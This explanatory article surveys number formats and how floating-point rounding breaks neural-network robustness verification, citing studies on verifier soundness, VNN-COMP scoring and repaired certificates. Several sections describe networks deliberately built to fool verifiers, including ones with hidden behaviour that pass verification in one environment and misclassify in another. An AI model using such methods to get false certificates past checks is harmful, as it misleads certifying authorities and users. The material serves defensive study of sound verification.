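# Number systems for verified AI: floating-point numbers, rationals and computable reals

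## What kinds of numbers can a program or a proof use?

Real numbers are the points on a continuous line. They include the whole numbers, the fractions, and numbers such as √2 and π that cannot be written as fractions. In theorems about neural networks, inputs, weights and outputs are usually real numbers. But a real number can have infinitely many digits and a computer has finite memory, so every program uses some substitute for the real numbers. The substitutes differ in which numbers they can represent, whether their sums and products are exact, and whether a program can always tell which of two numbers is larger.

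A common safety claim shows where the real numbers come in. A classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as an image, and computes one score per class; its answer is the class with the highest score. Tiny changes to an image can flip the answer, so researchers try to prove that no such change exists near a given image x*. With c for the correct class and f_i(x) for the score of class i, the claim, close to the form in which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state it, is:

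for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, and for every class i, f_c(x) − f_i(x) ≥ 0.

The double bars denote the distance between two inputs, for instance the largest change to any pixel. The difference f_c(x) − f_i(x) is the margin. Each coordinate of x, the radius ε, the weights inside f, the scores and the margin are all real numbers. The claim covers infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot prove it.

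The function f in this claim is the real-number network, which is what the network would compute in exact arithmetic. The deployed network is the function that the program computes on particular hardware, including rounding. Szász and colleagues write it with an extra argument for the environment, which covers the number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations. If that order varies between runs, an input can have several possible outputs, and the safety claim has to hold for all of them. The real-number and deployed networks usually differ even on inputs that the machine stores exactly, and some deployed networks break guarantees that hold for their real-number versions.

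A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim for every input in a region. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property it receives. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a program that always outputs "unknown" is sound and one that always outputs "proved" is complete. Some verifiers also produce a certificate, which is evidence that a simpler program can check. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a formal proof. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a network once inside Lean and then interprets the same definition over exact reals, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, so it is clear which function a theorem is about.

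In the theory of computation, a question is decidable if some program always halts with the correct yes or no. It is semi-decidable if some program halts whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when it is no. The standard example of a semi-decidable question is whether a given program ever halts, since running the program until it halts confirms that the answer is yes.

### Integers, fixed-point numbers and rationals

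Integers are the easy case, because sums, products and comparisons are exact as long as the result fits in the space set aside for it. The largest signed 16-bit integer is 32,767. Zimmermann's *The IEEE 754 Standard*, a set of training slides from the French research institute Inria, traces the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to a speed that exceeded this limit during a conversion.

A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a fixed scale. With a scale of 1/256, the integer 384 stands for 1.5, and neighbouring values are always 1/256 apart. Addition is exact unless it overflows, but a product has twice as many digits after the point, so the program must round it. The arithmetic takes little computation, and the rounding error of each product has the same absolute bound whatever the size of the numbers. Szász and colleagues suggest that this bounded error could allow sound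 verification of running networks.

Small errors still add up. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery counted time in tenths of a second and stored 1/10 as a 24-bit fixed-point number, cutting off the remaining digits. Each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was off by 0.34 seconds. A Scud missile travels about half a kilometre in that time, according to Zimmermann, and the battery missed one that killed 28 soldiers.

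A rational number is a pair of integers, a numerator and a denominator. Sums, products and quotients are exact, and comparison is decidable because, for positive denominators, a/b < c/d exactly when ad < cb. But the integers can become very long. Multiplying two fractions roughly adds the lengths of their denominators, so a program that starts from a fraction with a 10-bit denominator and squares it thirty times can end with a denominator of about ten billion bits. Rationals also can't exactly represent the values a network gets from the exponential function, since the exponential of any non-zero fraction is irrational.

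The algebraic numbers include the rationals and all other roots of nonzero polynomials with integer coefficients, such as √2, which solves x² − 2 = 0. A program can store the polynomial together with an interval that contains that root and no other. It can then calculate and compare exactly, though this often takes a lot of computation. Neither π nor e is algebraic.

### Floating-point numbers

Nearly all neural networks run on floating-point numbers or on short integers derived from them. A floating-point number is scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. It has a sign s, a significand m holding the significant digits, and an exponent e, and represents (−1)^s × m × 2^e. The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their magnitude. In the 64-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2^-52, and the next after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2. *Improving assurance of high-consequence systems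 using formal methods and automated reasoning* (2025), from the American national laboratory Sandia, says that floating point offers better efficiency and productivity than fixed point, but warns that its errors can accumulate.

The rules come from IEEE 754, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2019) is the current version, and a working group is preparing the next one for 2029. The 64-bit format has 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significand. The first digit of a normal binary significand is always 1, so it is not stored, and the 52 bits give 53 digits of precision. Machine learning also relies heavily on bfloat16, a 16-bit format outside the standard that has the exponent range of the 32-bit format but drops most of its significand digits.

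| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Largest finite number | Smallest normal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary16 | 11 | 2^-11 | 65,504 | 2^-14 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^-8 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^-126 |
| binary32 | 24 | 2^-24 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^-126 |
| binary64 | 53 | 2^-53 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 2^-1022 |

The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. The IEEE standard requires the four arithmetic operations and the square root to behave as if the machine found the exact result and then rounded it. The default is to round to the nearest floating-point number, choosing the one whose last digit is even in a tie. Unless the result is too large or too small for the format, a computed sum or product therefore equals the exact one times (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u. Programs can also select rounding upward, downward or toward zero.

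This makes each basic operation fully predictable, but a whole program can still give different results on different systems. For functions such as the exponential and the logarithm, the IEEE standard only recommends correct rounding, so two software libraries can return different last digits. Compilers can also change the result by merging a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. Zimmermann gives a one-line example in which the last digit of a × b + c changes with the compiler's optimisation setting.

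Rounding starts before any arithmetic, when the program reads its constants. In binary, 1/10 is the endless fraction 0.000110011001…, so no binary floating-point number equals it. Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of the programming language's tutorial, works out what a 64-bit machine stores instead. The task is to find a 53-bit integer J for which J/2^N comes closest to 1/10. Only N = 56 gives J the right length. Dividing 2^56 by 10 leaves a remainder of 6, more than half of 10, so J rounds up, to 7205759403792794. Halving the top and the bottom gives

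3602879701896397 / 2^55 = 0.10000000000000000555…

In this format the test 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 is false. The first addition is exact. The exact result of the second needs one more bit than the format can hold, so it lies halfway between two neighbouring floating-point numbers and is rounded to the upper one. The number 0.3 is stored as the lower one.

Order matters too. Take 2^53 + 1 in 64 bits. The nearest floating-point numbers are 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, equally far away, and the tie goes to 2^53. Hence

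(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

Szász and colleagues use this example with downward rounding, but the default rounding gives the same two answers. Floating-point addition is not associative. Each step was as accurate as the format allows, but the first answer retains none of the correct value. A neuron computes a long sum, and parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order on each run.

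Cancellation can even give a sum the wrong sign. Python's tutorial lists six numbers, the largest around 10^14, whose exact sum is about 8 × 10^-13. Adding them from left to right in 64-bit floating point gives about −0.005. If the sum were a classifier's margin, this error would lead to the wrong class.

IEEE 754 also has values for results that do not fit. Under default rounding, a result beyond the largest finite number overflows to +∞ or −∞. A non-zero result below the smallest normal number underflows to a subnormal number, which has fewer significant digits, or to zero. Subnormal numbers guarantee that x − y is zero only when x equals y. Zimmermann notes that this was not true of most computers before the standard. The standard has two zeros, +0 and −0, which compare as equal. However, 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞, so equal inputs can lead to very different outputs. Operations with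 no sensible answer, such as 0/0, ∞ − ∞ or the square root of −5, return NaN ("not a number"), and most operations on a NaN also return NaN.

Comparing two floating-point numbers is decidable in the sense that it always halts, since the machine inspects a fixed number of bits. But the machine compares the stored values, which include any rounding errors from earlier steps. Rounding two exact results once each can make unequal numbers equal but cannot reverse their order. A longer computation can reverse it, as the six-number sum shows.

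NaN complicates comparison further. Under the IEEE standard, a comparison has four possible outcomes, which are less than, equal, greater than and unordered. Any comparison with NaN is unordered, so NaN is not equal even to itself, and "not (x < y)" no longer means "x ≥ y". If a program stops a system when the margin is below zero, a NaN margin makes the test false and the system keeps running. A program that lets the system continue only when the margin is at least zero would stop it, because that test is also false for NaN.

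Some of these rules change in the very small formats being developed for machine learning. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) describes a proposed standard, P3109, that defines a family of formats through a few parameters. Version 4.0 of the working group's report, dated 26 June, is still labelled a draft (IEEE, 2026). The formats can be as short as 3 bits, with a single bit of precision. They have one zero, one NaN and optional infinities, and a program can choose to cap overflowing results at the largest finite number. In *FLoPS*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) formalised the draft in Lean and found several errors, which the working group then fixed. They also found that known properties of ExtractScalar, an algorithm that splits a number into parts, fail at one bit of precision. Proofs about IEEE 754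 arithmetic often assume a reasonable number of digits, so they need rechecking before anyone applies them to these formats.

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic gives up on a single answer and keeps two bounds. The interval [a, b] stands for some number between a and b, and the operations work on the endpoints:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

To multiply the intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the program computes ac, ad, bc and bd and takes the smallest and largest as the new bounds. On a real machine, it uses the directed rounding modes to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In 64 bits, 1/3 becomes an interval between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, 2^-54 apart. The result is rarely exact, but it always contains the true value. Each operation takes a few times as much computation as in plain floating point.

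Comparison still always halts, but it now has a third possible outcome. If one interval lies wholly below the other, the order of the true values is certain, whereas if the intervals overlap, the program cannot determine the order.

To use this, a verifier replaces each pixel of x* by the interval of values within ε of it, computes the whole network on intervals, and checks the lower bound of each margin. If none is below zero, the safety claim holds for every input in the region, at least for the real-number network. The method is sound but not complete, because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of one variable as if they could vary independently, a limitation called the dependency problem. For x in [0, 1], the expression x − x is always 0, but the rule for subtraction gives [−1, 1]. For x in [−1, 1], the true range of x² + x is [−1/4, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2],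 so a verifier could not confirm that x² + x never falls below −1/2.

Splitting the region helps. If [0, 1] is split into ten equal pieces, the computed range of x − x on each piece is [−0.1, 0.1]. However, halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image produces 2^784 boxes. Another remedy is affine arithmetic, which records where the uncertainty came from. It writes x as 1/2 + t/2, with t anywhere in [−1, 1], so x − x cancels to exactly 0.

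### Computable reals

A computable real is a real number given by a program that returns a rational approximation to any requested precision. *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (Park, Brauße and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the program takes a whole number n and returns an integer k such that k/2^n is within 1/2^n of the true value. All algebraic numbers are computable, and so are π and e. Most real numbers are not, because there are countably many programs and uncountably many reals.

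Arithmetic on computable reals combines the programs for the inputs into a program for the result. To approximate x + y to within 1/2^n, the new program runs the old ones to get x and y each to within 1/2^(n+2). Adding the two approximations gives an error of at most 1/2^(n+1), and rounding the total to the nearest multiple of 1/2^n adds at most 1/2^(n+1) more. Multiplication works the same way, with extra digits to allow for the size of the factors. Sums and products are exact in the sense that the program can always compute more digits.

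The amount of computation is hard to predict, because the inputs to a long calculation may need far more digits than the answer. Implementers therefore choose the approximations carefully. *Type classes for efficient exact real arithmetic in Coq* (2011) builds its reals on fractions whose denominators are powers of two. It also describes an earlier library that kept its fractions short by replacing each with the simplest one within a tolerance.

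 *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) lists other encodings, among them continued fractions and sequences of signed bits.

Computable reals differ most from the number systems above in how they are compared. To test whether x < y, a program computes closer and closer approximations of both numbers until they show which number is smaller. This takes finitely many steps if x is smaller, but the program runs forever if the numbers are equal. So x < y is semi-decidable, and no encoding makes equality decidable.

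Programs therefore use an approximate comparison, which *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) calls an ε-test. Given a tolerance t > 0, the program runs two searches side by side, one for evidence that x < y + t and one for evidence that y < x + t. At least one of these inequalities is always true, so the test always halts. When x and y are closer than t, both are true, and the answer can depend on which search finishes first or on which approximations the program receives. For a classifier, a program can confirm any positive margin in finite time, but if the margin is exactly zero, which the safety claim allows, it would search forever.

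## How can a proof over the real numbers fail for the deployed network?

A safety proof about a network can fail in use for two reasons. The first is verifier rounding, where the verifier's own rounding errors can lead it to report a false property of the real-number network as proved. The second is deployment mismatch, where the verifier's result is correct for the real-number network, but the deployed network computes something different. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier prevents verifier rounding but not deployment mismatch.

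### Verifier rounding

Many verifiers handle ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so a verifier can describe it exactly with linear equations and inequalities, plus yes-or-no variables for which neurons are active. The verifier passes this description to a solver, a general-purpose optimisation program that searches the region for an input that gets the wrong class. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the verifier reports the property as proved. MIPVerify, which works this way, is sound and complete in theory, but its solvers calculate in floating point.

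*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the resulting error can be. The test networks contain a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1 for a very large number ω. The exact answer is 1, but 64-bit floating point gives 0 if the machine adds the 1 before subtracting ω, as in the earlier example with 2^53. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The solver combines the terms in an order that the user can't easily control, and loses the 1. The rest of the network depends heavily on this value, so the error changes the final answer completely.

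The researchers tried 500 random settings of another parameter and 17 values of ω, using three solvers. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. They then modified a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, so that a small change to one pixel shifts the answer to the next digit. Every test image therefore either had a misclassified neighbour within the radius they checked or was misclassified even without the change. MIPVerify reported such neighbours for only 4.38% of the images, the same percentage as for the unmodified classifier.

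Verifier rounding caused this failure, because the real-number and deployed networks agreed and MIPVerify was wrong about both. Zombori and colleagues also found that they could defend against the attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two large terms no longer cancelled exactly. They left a remainder far larger than 1, so it no longer mattered whether the solver lost the 1. In about half of cases, the change permanently disables the hidden behaviour. In a perturbed network where the behaviour survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers offered this only as a defence against their own attack and expected that other attacks were possible.

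### Deployment mismatch

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran each of several ordinary trained networks, without changing its weights, using five implementations available in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The implementations, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors, differ only in how they compute convolutions, the layers that slide a small grid of weights across an image. In exact arithmetic, all five would give identical scores.

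One experiment tested the effect of rounding by changing a single pixel by at most a millionth, too little to switch any neuron on or off. Over that range, the scores of the real-number network follow a straight line, but the computed scores varied irregularly.

These jumps matter only where the margin is even smaller. To find such places, Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until MIPVerify could barely prove it safe. The smallest margin in the region was then almost zero, and they searched near the point where it occurred for an input that the deployed network would misclassify. They used 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They tested each image on five implementations, and the search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from the Winograd algorithm, a fast way to compute convolutions that has larger rounding errors than the other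 four implementations.

The experiment mainly exposed deployment mismatch, since the number of failures depended on the implementation. But MIPVerify also rounds, which may have contributed to some of the false proofs, and the experiment's design does not separate the two causes.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better on the same MNIST images. Its bounds are usually wider than the true range of the scores, so it proves a property only when the property holds with some margin. It verified 29 of the 32 original images and none of the dimmed ones. But when Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, they found false proofs by CROWN for all five implementations.

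Jia and Rinard rejected the idea of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the numerical errors are not guaranteed to be smaller than this buffer, and someone who chooses the network's weights can magnify them. They also considered solvers that calculate exactly, but the results would hold only for a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered this.

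### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the real-number network, even though the verifier calculates in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce in its environment, including any variation between runs. They argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of is practically sound.

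Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues prove that its bounds also hold for the deployed network if the order of operations is known and the verifier follows it. If the deployed network has computed a in [a₁, a₂] and b in [b₁, b₂], then a + b is at least a₁ + b₁. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's rounded sum is at least a₁ + b₁ rounded down, which is the verifier's new lower bound. The upper bound works the same way, and so do the other operations. The bounds therefore contain every number the network computes, provided that the verifier and the network use the same number format.

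They also prove that the bounds can miss the output if the network computes in a different order. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026), a set of project slides, gives an example that adds 2^53, 1 and 1, whose exact sum is 2^53 + 2.

| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

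In the upper row, rounding removes each 1 as soon as the machine adds it. In the lower row, the two ones are added first, and their sum, 2, is large enough to change the result. If the verifier uses the lower order and the deployed network uses the upper one, the verifier's interval contains only the correct sum. The network outputs 2^53, which lies outside that interval, so the bounds are theoretically sound but not practically sound.

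Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help. A verifier that used rational numbers would get 2^53 + 2 in any order of addition, so it would miss the network's output whenever the network added in an order that rounded to a different result. Wide bounds sometimes happen to cover the deployed network's rounding errors, but extra precision narrows the bounds, so they may no longer cover those errors.

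A proof can also fail when the verifier and the deployed network use different number formats. The expression 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. A verifier that uses 64-bit intervals computes the bounds [1, 1], which exclude the 32-bit result.

Checking every order separately is impractical for all but the shortest sums, because n numbers can be added two at a time in 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3) ways, not counting swaps such as a + b and b + a. Three numbers can be added in 3 ways and ten numbers in about 34 million. A single neuron with a 28-by-28 image as input adds 784 products, and its rounding errors carry into the next layer. Szász and colleagues argue that this is why practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness.

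They also tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different environments. One MNIST network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. Random guessing would get about 10%, so the lower figure reflects a deliberate change of behaviour rather than a general loss of quality. Some networks responded to the precision of the arithmetic and others to the order of additions. Every verifier they listed failed the precision test and the hardest of the ordering tests. Such a network is more useful to an attacker than a failure at the edge of a region, because it can pass verification in one environment and misclassify nearly everything in another.

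The same group may provide a remedy. In February 2026 Szász described two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which account for changes in the order of operations. According to the slides, they can bound the errors that these networks exploit, and a paper was in preparation.

### Accidents and attacks

Most of these failures involved networks or images that researchers had prepared to cause them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how far they occur in ordinary use. The experiments used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact rational arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. This rules out verifier rounding, so any false certificate must come from deployment mismatch.

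The certifier relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. For each competing class i it computes a number L_i such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L_i × d. It then certifies an input x for radius ε if, for every competing class i,

f_c(x) − f_i(x) > L_i × ε.

Each L_i has to hold for all inputs, so it usually overstates how much the margin can change near x. This slack might absorb the rounding errors, but it isn't guaranteed to.

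Murray searched for pairs of inputs that lie within a certified radius of each other but that the deployed network classifies differently. The search covered three trained classifiers, one each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (a set of pictures of clothing), and stopped after finding 30 pairs for each. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 in 16-bit floating point, about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 in 32-bit, and about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 in 64-bit. They therefore grow roughly in step with the unit roundoff of the format.

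For comparison, ordinary images store each pixel in 8 bits, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. The largest 32-bit radius is about two thousand times smaller than this change. The largest 16-bit radius is more than twice this change, which is less reassuring because machine learning often uses 16-bit formats.

Murray next searched for failures that a normal user might encounter, starting from unmodified test images that the certifier had approved at the standard radii for these classifiers (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). The search found no other 8-bit images within the radius that the 32-bit network would classify differently. To overturn a certificate here, the rounding errors would have to exceed both the amount by which the image passed the test and the overstatement in L_i, and in ordinary 32-bit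 networks they are far too small. The search could have missed a counterexample, but the result fits this explanation well.

The last experiment altered the weights. In exact arithmetic, the altered network adds large values that later cancel, and it behaves almost exactly like the original. In floating point, the cancellation leaves rounding errors, which increased the gap between the real-number and deployed networks about a millionfold. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images.

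| Classifier with altered weights | Standard radius | Certificates refuted | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds, because the search does not find every counterexample. The certifier cannot detect the problem, because the Lipschitz constants are identical to those of the original network and the margins are nearly identical. Larger constants would not help either. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore repairs the certificate by adding a separate bound on the rounding error.

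Accidental failures look rare at useful radii for people who verify networks they trained themselves. The direct evidence comes from three small image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, and extending it to 16-bit formats without checking would be risky. When someone else supplies the weights, failures may be deliberate. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and Zombori and colleagues describe an authority that certifies AI systems. In both cases, the supplier may have a reason to want a false proof. A proof over the real numbers offers little protection against such a supplier, who may also control the software that runs the network after approval, including the order of its additions.

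### Competition rules and file formats

Rounding has also caused trouble in the field's main contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Entrants receive a network and a property, and either report the property as proved or supply a counterexample. A correct answer gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so if two tools give different answers, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample. The tool that proposed it wins only if the property fails there.

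In 2025 this procedure broke down in some cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier competitions. They scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting any counterexample that came within 10^-6 of violating the property. The number of answers marked as incorrect, or as lacking a counterexample, changed considerably in the main track:

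| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. SobolBox is a special case because it samples inputs and does not attempt a sound proof. For the other tools, the tolerance added 51 incorrect answers, and the totals show that in every case the tool had reported the property as proved. Nobody had designed these problems to exploit rounding, but a change of one millionth was enough to put those proofs in doubt. Some of the competition's problems are artificial tests, so the count is little evidence of how often this happens in real applications.

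Both rules have flaws. Without a tolerance, the organisers can reject a counterexample that works on the machine where a tool found it. Adding one can make them penalise a correct proof, because a property that holds by less than 10^-6 then counts as violated. Kaulen and colleagues left the choice to later competitions and suggested research into counterexamples that work on all hardware. The organisers also check a proof only when another tool proposes a counterexample, so a false proof that all the tools agree on would earn points for all of them unless the organisers already knew the answer.

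Part of the confusion came from VNN-LIB, the file format in which the competition states its properties. The network is stored in a separate file in the widely used ONNX format. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no way to specify the type of number. A verifier could therefore treat a 32-bit network as a function on the real numbers, and nothing in the VNN-LIB file showed whether the proof was about the 32-bit network or the real-number version.

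Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, announced on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025, makes the choice explicit. Each input and output now has a declared type, such as 32-bit floating point, and arithmetic and comparisons follow the rules of that type (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*). A separate type called "real" explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on the real numbers. A query that uses this type must use it throughout. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be unsound for the deployed network. They included the type because many existing verifiers work only this way, and they did not want to exclude them from the standard.

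The new types specify which arithmetic a proof is supposed to cover, but they do not by themselves determine what the deployed network computes. The meaning of a 32-bit query depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition of its operations. A working group began writing one for part of the format in 2024 and had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. VNN-LIB 2.0 also assumes that each network computes a single function, so it does not cover networks whose order of additions varies between runs.

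## How can a guarantee be proved for the floating-point network itself?

VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a user state a property of the 32-bit network, but a verifier still needs a way to prove it. The verifier can prove that the real-number network satisfies the property by some margin, and then prove that rounding error cannot exceed that margin. It can also model the program directly, including the rounding of each operation. Alternatively, developers can switch the deployed network to fixed-point numbers or integers, whose errors are easier to bound.

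### Adding a rounding allowance to a real-number proof

The usual starting point is the standard model of floating-point arithmetic. Write fl(x ∘ y) for the computed result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. If the result does not overflow, then

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u.

Here δ is the relative error of the operation, and u is the unit roundoff. The term η accounts for the error in products and quotients that underflow, where no relative bound holds. It is at most half the smallest subnormal number (a bound of 2^-150 in 32-bit floating point), and it is zero for addition and subtraction.

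A neuron computes a sum of n products, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. The program rounds each product once and then carries it through at most n − 1 additions, each of which rounds again. Each product therefore picks up at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Leaving underflow aside, its relative error is at most

γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1,

and the error of the whole sum is at most γ_n × (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|). The absolute values are necessary because large products of opposite sign can cancel while their rounding errors remain. No order of addition sends a product through more than n − 1 additions, so the bound holds for every order. Interval bounds computed in one fixed order lack this property.

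For a neuron that reads a 28-by-28 image, n is 784:

| Format | γ_784 |
|---|---|
| binary64 | 8.7 × 10^-14 |
| binary32 | 4.7 × 10^-5 |
| binary16 | 0.47 |
| bfloat16 | about 20 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the bound on the error is nearly half the combined size of the products, and in bfloat16 it is about twenty times their combined size. Real errors are usually much smaller because upward and downward roundings partly cancel, but a worst-case proof can't rely on that.

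### Murray's certificate

Murray, whose altered networks defeated a certifier based on Lipschitz constants, also built a repaired version of the certifier that tracks rounding error through the network layer by layer.

Layer k multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_k, adds a bias vector b_k and applies the ReLU activation function. The aim is to find a number D_k such that the computed output of layer k lies within distance D_k of the exact output for every input within ε of x. Distances and lengths are Euclidean. The spectral norm ‖W_k‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Because rounding errors depend on absolute values, the certificate also uses ‖|W_k|‖, the spectral norm of W_k with all minus signs removed.

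The certifier first bounds the length of the exact outputs. The input has length at most r_0 = ‖x‖ + ε. ReLU never makes a vector longer, so the output of layer k has length at most

r_k = ‖W_k‖ r_(k−1) + ‖b_k‖.

The error after layer k has two parts. The layer receives an input that is already off by up to D_(k−1), and it can stretch this old error by a factor of ‖W_k‖. It also rounds its own operations. Adding the bias rounds each neuron's sum once more, so the relative factor is γ_(n+1) instead of γ_n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. These roundings act on the computed input, whose length is at most r_(k−1) + D_(k−1). Collecting the terms gives

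D_k = α_k D_(k−1) + β_k,

α_k = ‖W_k‖ + γ_(n+1) ‖|W_k|‖,

β_k = γ_(n+1) ‖|W_k|‖ r_(k−1) + u‖b_k‖ + a tiny term for underflow.

The recurrence starts from D_0 = 0, because the certificate covers only inputs that the machine can store exactly.

In an invented example, the first layer has 784 inputs, no biases, ‖W₁‖ = 1 and ‖|W₁|‖ = 5, and the input has length 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, D₁ is about 0.0023. A second layer with 128 inputs and the same norms adds about 0.0004, so D₂ is about 0.0027. In 16-bit arithmetic, D₁ alone would be about 23, which is a correct bound but a useless one, because the exact output has length at most 10.

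The standard model fails if anything overflows, so the certifier has to rule out overflow for the whole region. The computed input to layer k has length at most r_(k−1) + D_(k−1). Let S be this bound times the length of a neuron's weight vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the neuron's products add up to at most S. The layer cannot overflow if, for every neuron, S(1 + γ_n) plus the largest bias and a tiny allowance for underflow is below the largest finite number in the format. This check uses D_(k−1), and D_k relies on the check, so the certifier alternates between the two as it moves through the network.

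At the last layer, what matters is the margin. Write m(x) for the exact margin over a competing class i and m̂(x) for the difference between the two computed scores. The same reasoning as before bounds the gap between m and m̂, by E_centre at x itself and by E_ball anywhere in the region. The program rounds the two scores separately, so the bound assumes that their errors may add up. For any x′ within ε of x,

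m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

≥ m(x) − L_i ε − E_ball

≥ m̂(x) − E_centre − L_i ε − E_ball.

The certifier therefore accepts x if, for every competing class i,

m̂(x) > L_i ε + E_centre + E_ball.

The argument switches to exact margins and back because its middle step needs a Lipschitz constant, and the floating-point network has no usable one. For example, the function 1 + x has Lipschitz constant 1 over the real numbers, but not in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 2^-24, the exact sum lies halfway between two floating-point numbers and rounds down to 1. At the next larger input, 2^-47 away, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2^-23, so the output changes by about 17 million times as much as the input. A largest ratio exists only because a 32-bit format has finitely many inputs, and it is far too large to certify anything useful.

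### What the certificate costs

Murray tested the method on six fully connected ReLU networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. Three were the image classifiers from the earlier attacks. The others classify particle-physics data (HIGGS) and handwritten characters (two versions of EMNIST). The last three columns give the percentage of test inputs that the network classified correctly and the certifier approved.

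| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Real-number certificate | Floating-point certificate | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

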